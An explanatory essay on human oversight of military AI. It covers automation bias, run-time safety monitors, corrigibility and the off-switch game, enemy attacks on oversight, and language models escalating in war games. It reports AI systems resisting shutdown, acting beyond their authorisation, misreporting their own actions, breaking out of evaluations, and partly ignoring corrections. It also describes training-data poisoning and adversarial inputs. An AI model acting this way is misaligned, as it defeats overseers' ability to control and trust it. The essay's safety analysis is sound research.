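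Human intervention sometimes makes things worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of an F/A-18 catapulted off an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security.

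Her example works because a catapult launch is the same problem every time, so engineers can test the computer on it thousands of times. The task of telling a school from a barracks in an enemy country varies much more, and a human reviewer may have information the software lacks.

Human error is therefore a good reason to use software, but a weaker reason to remove the reviewer. Suppose analysts working alone would pick 150 wrong targets in every 1,000, and the software picks 100. Using the software prevents 50 wrongful strikes. A careful reviewer prevents another 80, and even the hurried reviewer prevents 20. Dropping the reviewer makes sense only if her wrongful refusals and delays do more harm than the errors she catches would, or if, as on the catapult, she tends to replace right answers with wrong ones.

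### Making reviewers better

Training is the usual proposal. Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to reduce automation bias because they can control who uses a system, test it thoroughly and train its users hard. Her argument is sensible, but she reports no measurements of how much the training helps. Her survey with Horowitz suggests that the depth of training matters, and that staff should learn where a system fails as well as how to operate it.

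A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each catch 20% of errors independently together catch 36%, and two who each catch 80% catch 96%. But at Minab, a second person reading the same outdated entry would probably have approved it too. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had looked at the site itself, but those remarks never reached the people planning the strike. This is good evidence for giving the second reviewer separate sources and the power to stop a strike. Officials are unsure whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised doubts about the school.

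Enforced delay has some experimental support outside war. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with AI advice. Some had to wait for the advice or commit to their own answer before they saw it. These participants followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who simply received advice with an explanation. The designs that helped participants most tended to be the ones they liked least, so busy officers may well look for ways around such a system.

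A warning is of little use if a senior officer in a hurry can dismiss it. A stricter design would block any fixed target from going forward until someone had attached a recent image and confirmed what the building was for. Nobody appears to have tested such a block in a real campaign, but it would take little effort for targets that planners have known about for years.

Better displays could also help. The consoles on the Vincennes showed an aircraft's altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. An arrow might have corrected the crew's belief that the airliner was diving. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies,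 but gave no figures. The new checks may also encourage the habit officials described before the strike, because staff now have more reason to expect a warning and may look less carefully when none appears.

### Who takes the blame?

Some critics suspect that the supervisor's main job is to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and an operator with little real control over an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect its makers and managers. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving each target fits this description. She formally approves every strike, but other people decided how many targets she would see and what her screen would show.

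At Minab, responsibility has so far spread among analysts, commanders and political leaders. Annett and Giordano warn that authority becomes diffuse in this way as systems grow more autonomous, because designers, commanders and operators each hold part of it.

Making a person responsible is still useful if that person can reduce the risk. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had given the order to fire, and an officer who expects to have to say that has a reason to be careful. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules for accidents with autonomous systems, as they have for ships that run aground. Navies commonly hold a captain responsible for a grounding even if he was asleep at the time, because he trained the crew and approved the watch. By the same reasoning, the commander who set the pace bears most of the responsibility for a wrongful strike after a 20-second review.

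## Can the machine be built to respect limits and stop when told?

Engineers can reduce a hurried reviewer's work by building limits into the weapon. Suppose a drone searches a valley for tanks. To prevent attacks outside the valley, a programmer can write a rule that disarms the warhead near the edge, and run it on a separate chip. The rule fits on a page, so a colleague can check it. To keep the drone from attacking ambulances, developers have to train its recognition software on thousands of images. Training sets millions of numbers in the software, and nobody can tell what it has learned by reading them.

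### Limits outside the learned software

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As his instructor radioed him for the third time, a system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce a design in which a simple monitor checks a more complicated controller and overrides it when necessary.

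The controller can be a pilot or a neural network. The monitor needs only the aircraft's state and the controller's latest command, so engineers can verify it separately from the controller. They don't have to repeat that work when somebody retrains the network.

A monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Similarly, if a drone flies at 50 metres per second and needs 250 metres to turn, a geographic fence must trigger at least 250 metres before the boundary. Half a second of delay adds 25 metres and an error in the drone's estimated position might add another 30, so the fence must trigger 305 metres before the boundary.

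*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this architecture prevents collisions in groups of F-16s even when the neural networks flying them sometimes give unsafe commands. Such proofs apply to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft behaves very differently.

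*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to be able to carry out the mission. For a strike drone, it could disarm the warhead and land. A ship under missile attack has no harmless fallback, because the missiles may sink it if it holds fire.

Several kinds of limit can run outside the learned software:

| Limit | What triggers it | What it leaves open |
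|---|---|---|
| Geographic fence | The drone nears the edge of an approved area | Attacks on the wrong object inside the area |
| Timer | A set time has passed since launch | Errors before the time runs out |
| Arming switch | A person or a fixed condition, such as distance flown, arms the warhead | Errors after arming |
| Strike counter | The system has used its permitted number of shots | Errors among those shots |
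| Separate abort channel | A person sends a stop command straight to the fuse or motor | Harm done before the command arrives |

US policy already requires some of this. Under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense expects an autonomous weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or get further input from an operator. The 2023 revision added the area limit. It also stopped requiring that testing and training "ensure" this behaviour and required "sufficient confidence" in it instead, which CNAS calls a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how learned software will behave.

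All these limits depend on things a simple device can measure, such as position, time or a count, but no such device can determine whether a person is a soldier. A fence could keep weapons away from schools only if someone has marked them on its map. At Minab the database listed the school as a military site, so a fence based on it would not have stopped the missiles.

### Why trained behaviour is harder to test

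Engineers can test a written rule at its edges. If a drone's geofence works at 304 and 306 metres, at both high and low speeds, an engineer who has read the code has good reason to expect it to work in between. Such tests don't give the same assurance about learned software, which may recognise a truck in two photographs and fail on a third that looks much the same to a person.

Testers also can't try every situation. If a scene varies in ten ways, such as weather, light, terrain, camouflage and viewing angle, and each has five possible values, there are 9.8 million combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take nearly 19 years, so testers use a sample. If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. That means below about 1% after 300 tests and below about 0.1% after 3,000.

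The standard in civil aviation is far stricter, with a catastrophic failure acceptable only if it is rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) puts the testing needed for an autonomous controller at possibly hundreds of billions of hours.

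These figures also assume that the tests resemble the war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how this assumption can fail even with varied training data. In its example, developers train a weapon on many climates but field-test it only in temperate Europe. They adjust the software after each trial to improve its performance there, and nobody notices that it gets worse in the tropics because nobody tests it there. Updates cause a related problem because the directive calls for a new review after a substantial change to a model but, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note, doesn't define "substantial".

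External limits can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose 300 tests without a failure show that a drone's navigation software heads out of the approved area on fewer than one flight in 100. Another 3,000 show that the external fence fails to stop it less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are unrelated, the drone escapes on fewer than one flight in 100,000. Testing the whole drone for a failure that rare would take about 300,000 flights. This reduction disappears if both parts rely on the same satellite signal, because one fault could then disable both. It also applies only to escapes from the area, so testing for strikes on the wrong vehicle takes as long as before.

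### Corrigibility

External limits work as long as the software inside them can't get around them. Some AI researchers worry about systems that could, and study how to build AI that doesn't resist correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. It must tolerate or assist people's attempts to change it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate them, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must ensure that any new systems it creates meet the same requirements.

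People need to be able to correct an AI because they may give it the wrong goal or change their minds. The AI may also learn the right goal in training but apply it wrongly in new conditions, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains.

Software that picks whichever action has the highest expected score won't be corrigible by default, meaning it may resist being corrected or shut down. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if it is shut down first, and there is a 20% chance that people will press its shutdown button before it finishes. Its expected score is 8. If it can disable the button and lose only one point, its expected score rises to 9, so it disables the button. It would do this even without a built-in drive to stay on, as long as its planning takes the button into account.

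The obvious remedy is to award points for shutting down, but the right number is hard to set. At 15 points, leaving the button alone is worth 11 and provoking someone to press it is worth 14, again after subtracting one point for interfering. Soares and colleagues warn that such a system might do harm on purpose to get itself shut down. At exactly 10 points, the system gains nothing by preventing or provoking a press. But it also gains nothing from a working button, so it has no reason to repair a broken one.

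Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. They also rejected simply penalising bad behaviour or blocking it from outside, since a very capable system might get around the barrier. They compared such measures to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Their position is close to the opposite of the advice behind Auto GCAS, but the two can be reconciled because Soares and colleagues had in mind systems at or above human intelligence. They agree that a simple program can easily be made to stop at the press of a button.

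A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* still found little progress toward goals that are both useful and corrigible. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, has since claimed the first complete solution for a formal version of the problem. His agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority, with waiting for human approval at the top and the task at the bottom, so no gain on the task can outweigh a loss on a goal above it.

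The basic version of the solution is awkward for a weapon because the agent waits for a person whenever it can, and armed forces want to remove that delay. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and good outcomes are independent, so a perfectly obedient system can still do harm if its supervisor is careless. If an adversary has tampered with the agent, no general method can determine whether it will stay corrigible, though checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

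Obeying every stop command may not be desirable. If an officer mistakenly stops a missile-defence battery halfway through a salvo, people may die because it complied. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore narrows the task to designing agents that don't try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. For a weapon, somebody would have to write down those circumstances, and who may request a shutdown, before the war.

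### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is built to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Her decision gives it evidence about the action, which is probably good if she allows it and probably bad if she stops it.

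Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting alone is worth 4 on average (8 − 4). A person who never makes mistakes would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 8 on average.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She then loses a share *e* of the 8 points from good actions and lets through a share *e* of the 4 points of harm. Deferring is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. Any cost of waiting, such as a target that escapes, lowers that limit:

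| Cost of waiting | Deferring pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% of the time |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | Never |

Combat pushes on both columns. It makes waiting more expensive, and it makes people err more often because they are tired and rushed.

Real reviewers make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. A careful reviewer who stops 80% of bad actions and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones raises the value of the decision from 4, when the machine acts alone, to 6.8. A hurried reviewer who stops only 20% of bad actions, with the same 5% of wrong refusals, raises it to 4.4, so she adds nothing if waiting for her loses 0.4.

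The robot's confidence also matters. If it estimates a 99% chance that an action is good instead of 80%, acting alone is worth 9.7, and deferring is better only if the person overseeing it errs less than about 2% of the time. That is reasonable if the 99% is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a targeting program can be just as confident in conditions it has never encountered, where a person's objection is most valuable.

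Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The original game covers a single decision and makes the person the robot's only source of information about what is good. A robot that could learn from other sources might gain by disabling the switch, finding out more and deciding for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any pattern of human error and robot belief.

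### From guided drones to planning agents

No guided drone in Ukraine is known to do this calculation. The drones' software has no model of the pilot or the off switch. If a drone doesn't respond to an abort command, the likely causes are a jammed link or a fault. For now, the calculation better describes a commander's decision about whether the drone should wait for approval.

General-purpose AI agents, by contrast, are programs built on large language models that interpret instructions in ordinary language, plan many steps and use other software to carry them out. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was building a network of such agents to give commanders better information, according to NDTV. He said human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision.

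*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that agents can fail in ways that older machines can't. An agent can misread an order, which a drone following fixed waypoints cannot do, or accept a correction and then plan around it. In the paper's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones run by agents watch a river crossing, and an enemy feeds them false signs of a valuable target. The commander tells the agents to disregard the target. One agent acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, because it has gathered more of the false evidence than the others.

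Nobody has measured this in a real military system. The scenario suggests a useful test, which compares how much an agent's behaviour changes after an order with how much it should have changed. Sahoo would require at least 90% of the expected change for large corrections and 60% for moderate ones. He would also give each agent a budget of irreversible actions. Every step uses up some of the budget, and the agent must stop for approval when none is left. He puts enforcement outside the agent's control.

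Simmons-Edler and colleagues would go further and ban AI that gives orders to soldiers, though they don't ask for a person to approve every low-level decision. They argue that these AI systems often invent facts and are confident when wrong, and that people trust fluent answers too readily. An agent that only makes recommendations can't fire a weapon, but soldiers may carry out its plan.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

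The agents that companies tested in 2026 did not always stay within their instructions. In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle long tasks with little supervision. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had found the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and did not always accurately report what it had done. It was worse on these points than its predecessor.

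It was also better at finishing difficult work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to balance an agent's persistence against its respect for limits. A military buyer would face the same trade-off, because an agent that gives up at every obstacle is useless in a war, but one that works around obstacles may also work around its restrictions.

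The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra and found it more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulation. Outside simulation, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to be offline. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The external check worked, but such a slow stop would not help an officer whose battery has begun firing at an airliner.

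These results may not carry over to weapons. The agents had software tools and open-ended tasks, while a guidance module has one task and no tools. Evaluators often design tests to provoke bad behaviour, so a failure rate in a test doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. A military version might have different training and tighter permissions, but in the field there could also be poorer data and less time to investigate odd behaviour than in a laboratory. The evidence is most relevant to planning agents built on the same kinds of model, and it is a good reason not to rely on training alone to keep those agents within their orders.

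### The engineers' reply

Engineers can answer that most weapons don't need a solution to corrigibility. A weapon with one narrow job, separate safety hardware and a long test record can be dependable even if nobody fully understands its learned part. Hobbs and colleagues describe run time assurance as the emerging standard approach for autonomous systems, with uses in cars, aircraft and spacecraft.

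Missile defence suits this approach because its targets have unusual physical properties, such as high speed. Suppose a ship's launcher has a separate lock that blocks automatic fire at anything slower than 600 metres per second. The lock would allow automatic fire at the missile in the earlier example, which flies at 850 metres per second, but not at an airliner flying at 250, even if the software has labelled the airliner a missile. It would also block automatic fire at slower missiles and drones, but an officer has more time to check those. Something flying at 250 metres per second takes two minutes to cover 30 kilometres. The ship would then fire without human approval only when there is no time to get it and the lock rules out the worst mistake, shooting down an airliner.

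A speed lock needs its own sensor. If it had relied on the same faulty tracking as the Patriot batteries in 2003, it might have allowed their launches. The method also doesn't work for every target. No simple measurement distinguishes a soldier from a farmer, so the engineers' reply is strong for missile defence but weak for a drone hunting people near a village.

Staged testing lets developers find faults while somebody can still intervene. In the US flight-test project Have Leash, as planned in 2022, a neural network would steer an aircraft into formation beside a crewed one. A monitor would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft within set boundaries, other safety trips would confine it to part of its normal flight range, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. After trials like these, a force can first field a weapon under supervision in one sector, then widen the area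 or reduce the supervision.

Such a record is good evidence about faults that arise by chance, but much weaker evidence about faults that somebody causes on purpose. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that earlier work had calculated how often a monitor with known random errors would fail, but that no known earlier work had dealt with an attacker who corrupts the monitor's measurements.

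## What happens to oversight in a fight against an active enemy?

Suppose a drone's software mistakes a shed for a rocket launcher whenever a certain pattern of light and shade falls on the roof, which happens in one scene out of 1,000. A tester who tries 300 scenes has a 74% chance of never seeing the fault. If the pattern stays that rare at the front, the fault will seldom matter there. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every shed in the area, and the drones will waste their warheads.

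Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues that this danger exists in any system that reliably gives the same output for the same input, because someone who studies the system can design inputs that mislead it. Researchers have shown that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make image-recognition software classify it with high confidence as a speed-limit sign.

Combat can also defeat a safeguard without any deception. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army put launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. Before the second fatal shootdown, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" status, intending only to prepare them, but the system fired automatically. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the officer either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under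 pressure. On a test range, the crew could have found the mistake and run the exercise again.

### How an enemy can attack oversight

To stop a wrongful strike, a supervisor needs accurate information, enough time and a working link to the weapon. Jamming disrupts the link, and often the information too, because the same radio signal may carry the weapon's video. The enemy may also try to halt the weapon by faking the stop command, so the weapon has to check who sent it. A stricter check makes the weapon more likely to reject a real command that jamming has garbled.

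Enemies use decoys and disguises to corrupt the information that human overseers rely on. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people must stay in or on the loop because they can recognise tricks that fool software. Any driver would still recognise a stop sign altered with tape to mislead software, but an officer who sees only a label and a confidence score is less likely to notice such a trick. Armies also built decoys to fool people long before this software existed. A reviewer therefore gives the most protection when she sees the original image, because the enemy then has to deceive both her and the software.

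An enemy can also corrupt data before the battle by altering training images so that the software learns to mistake one kind of vehicle for another. The software then works exactly as trained, so nothing looks wrong during an attack. It will also pass testing if the test images come from the same corrupted collection. The group says it is unclear how well current checks on the origin of training data would catch this in military systems.

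Reviewers' time is perhaps the easiest part of oversight for an enemy to attack. Six reviewers who spend ten minutes on each target can check 36 targets an hour. If the enemy puts out enough decoys for the software to propose 180 targets an hour, the commander can either cut each review to two minutes, which lets more errors through, or keep the ten-minute reviews and leave 144 proposals unexamined each hour, including some real targets.

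Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exemptions for time-critical defences and waivers for commanders. It draws partly on research with drivers, and says people given less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of a situation. A five-second minimum would limit one officer to 12 decisions a minute. An enemy who presented 20 targets a minute would force the commander to add officers, let some targets go or use the waiver.

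### When the link is lost

A weapon that loses contact with its operator can return, wait, continue or disable itself. Returning saves the weapon but takes it out of the attack. Waiting gives the link time to recover, but uses fuel and gives the enemy longer to shoot. Continuing may complete the mission, but nobody can stop a mistake. A weapon that disables itself can't make an unsupervised strike, but its owner loses it.

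The advocacy group says that the operational case for autonomy is strongest when communications are lost, and that the risks of unintended attacks and escalation are also highest then.

Suppose a force sends out 100 drones and the enemy jams the links to half of them. Operators let through one wrongful strike per 100 flights when the link works. The rate rises to eight per 100 when the link is jammed, because nobody can call off a bad attack and the jamming may also have disrupted the drone's navigation.

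If jammed drones abort, only 50 flights are completed. The enemy also sees the drones turn back and learns that jamming works. If it then jams 80 of the next 100, only 20 will attack. If jammed drones continue, all 100 flights are completed, but the expected number of wrongful strikes rises from 0.5 to 4.5. The 50 jammed flights, which continue without a supervisor, produce four of those strikes, or one for every 12.5 flights, compared with one for every 100 supervised flights.

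Limits set before launch offer a compromise. The commander might let a drone continue only if an operator has already approved its target, it will arrive within five minutes and no known civilian site is nearby. If 30 of the 50 jammed drones meet these conditions, and their error rate is five in 100, the results are:

| Rule after losing the link | Flights completed | Expected wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|
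| Return or disable | 50 | 0.5 |
| Continue within advance limits | 80 | 2 |
| Continue in every case | 100 | 4.5 |

Machine guidance in Ukraine often works roughly like the middle rule, since a pilot picks the target before the software takes over. The rule recovers many of the flights lost to jamming, with fewer than half the errors that would occur if every jammed drone continued. But the enemy can adapt by jamming drones earlier, before an operator has approved a target. If only ten of the 50 jammed drones then have approved targets, the force completes 60 flights instead of 80.

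The limits also reflect only what the commander knew when she set them. A family may later return to a farmhouse, or the soldiers inside may surrender. If a ceasefire begins at noon, the order to stop will not reach a drone that lost its link at 11:58. If the drone is allowed to attack for up to five minutes after losing its link, it can attack until 12:03. A drone that must fly 200 kilometres at 200 kilometres an hour needs a limit of at least an hour, so it may act on a much older decision.

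### When two automated forces meet

Two automated forces can drive each other into a larger fight than either side's engineers intended. Suppose two countries patrol a border with drones, and each country's software sends out 20% more drones than it last saw from the other side. If one side sends ten by mistake, the first reply is 12 drones, the second is about 14, and the tenth is about 62. At 30 seconds per reply, this takes five minutes, and officials might need longer than that to set up a telephone call. If each side instead replied with 10% fewer drones than it saw, the tenth reply would be three or four drones.

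Caution on one side may not be enough to prevent escalation. If one side replies with 30% more drones than it saw and the other with 10% fewer, the numbers still grow by 17% with each pair of replies (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). To make them shrink, the cautious side would have to send fewer than about 77% of the drones it saw. It can't calculate this threshold in advance because the other side keeps secret how its software reacts. Both systems may have passed all their tests, because the growth appears only when they fight each other.

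CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear that fast autonomous systems could cause "flash wars". CNAS (2021) describes a similar worry among Chinese scholars, who write of a battlefield "singularity", and Americans, who write of "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat too fast for people to follow. CNAS warns that if people hand control to machines at that point, they could lose control over escalation and find the war harder to end, even if competition made doing so seem necessary.

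The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour. US regulators traced much of the fall to one automated program selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program set its pace by how much others were trading and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. Nobody had designed the programs to work together. Deception may also have played a part. US authorities later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

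The market analogy understates some risks and overstates others. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and stock exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Two enemies have no shared exchange that can pause the fighting, and nobody can undo a missile strike. But drones take minutes to reach their targets and forces run out of them, so a border clash can't grow as quickly as a chain of trades.

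Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues in a 2020 article that defenders in cyber and electronic warfare will have to let machines respond on their own, because attacks will come at machine speed. It accepts that this raises the risk of escalation.

### A war game about thinking machines

RAND, an American research institute, examined these risks in a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, China, the United States and American allies in Asia all had large numbers of autonomous systems. RAND reports that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, much as a government might put its forces on alert.

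The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves in order. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, then held exercises with Japan in which the ships' missile defences were fully autonomous. On its AI's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not understand the purpose of this, and the blockade failed.

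China then began unrestricted submarine operations. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States decided to tolerate no more and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and US fleets, which withdrew.

RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, as they mostly did for Japan and the United States. Human decision-makers can pause, and a government has less reason to avenge a drone than a crew. China mostly did the reverse, letting machines make many decisions while people were in the line of fire. But attackers can also be more willing to strike uncrewed targets. China may have considered the cargo ship and the aircraft low-risk targets because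 nobody was on board.

The game also offers some support for the argument against relying on oversight. Japan and the United States escalated less, but they lost the initiative to China, which led in deciding when to escalate. One game can't separate the effects of AI from those of the players' aims and personalities. In this account, misunderstanding explains the key steps at least as well as speed does.

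### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have since tested AI models as decision-makers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight imaginary nations interacting over 14 days. In each run, one language model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested showed some escalation, most of them even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

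In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write down ways to reduce tension before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and reduced nuclear actions to zero. Making the model's output less random cut the score by up to 48%.

They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Their result does show that users can influence a model's advice with little effort, but it also suggests that careless or hostile wording could push the advice the other way. The score did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

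In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, each leader forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes a random "accident" replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, and only the side that made the move learned it was unintended.

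At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six out of eight games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Payne warns that a model may therefore look safe in one test and be dangerous in another, though the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

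*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a simpler experiment. Language models played a repeated security-dilemma game, and when the end was known in advance, every observed game resulted in conflict. Standard theory predicts this because nobody can punish a betrayal made in the last round, so each side expects one and has a reason to strike earlier.

Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Making concessions meant losing ground, and the game included no voters, allies or ruined cities to discourage escalation. The prompts described leaders modelled on the Cold War, and in one scenario the challenger was told that the opportunity might not come again. The absence of concessions is still striking, but it may partly reflect how the models interpreted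 the game.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, varying the country and the wording and asking each question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

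This test asked single questions, so it does not replicate Payne's games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. That alone could explain part of the difference in results. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap, from 47% to 95%, must come from other differences, such as the pressure of the game, its rules or the models.

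The models also often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once could get an unusual answer without knowing it. Asking several times would expose some of this inconsistency, but consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

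Models also chose nuclear options more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%). Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

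Simulations can reveal weaknesses like these before anyone relies on a model. They can't estimate the chance of a real war, because the designers choose the options and nobody suffers the consequences. A military system would also have different instructions, data and tools. Jensen and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so their figures don't show whether the models are more warlike than officials. They cite one direct comparison, a US–China war game with no nuclear options by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

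### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated an American missile launch, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead. Ground radars detected no missiles, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

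Petrov knew things that the alarm did not take into account. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose the system detects every attack and gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis that raises the nightly chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm has a 50% chance of being real. Petrov later put the odds that his alarm was real at about even.

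Even at those odds, waiting made sense. Missiles from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and the warning could be checked against the radars within minutes. Retaliating against a false alarm would have started a nuclear war. A ship's crew with 24 seconds to launch an interceptor has much less reason to wait, because a better reading may come too late and a mistaken launch usually does far less harm.

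James Johnson, a security scholar, argued in 2020 that AI advice will destabilise strategic decisions if it replaces human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. Most nuclear-armed states say that people will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but an assessment that has already left out the reasons for doubt could still mislead a leader.

But people don't reliably supply that doubt. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to bomb Cuba and invade. In RAND's game, the side that relied more on human judgment caused the first deaths. Another duty officer might have passed on the warning that Petrov stopped. Payne adds that every crisis since 1945 has ended without nuclear war, so luck may have played a larger part in human restraint than it appears.

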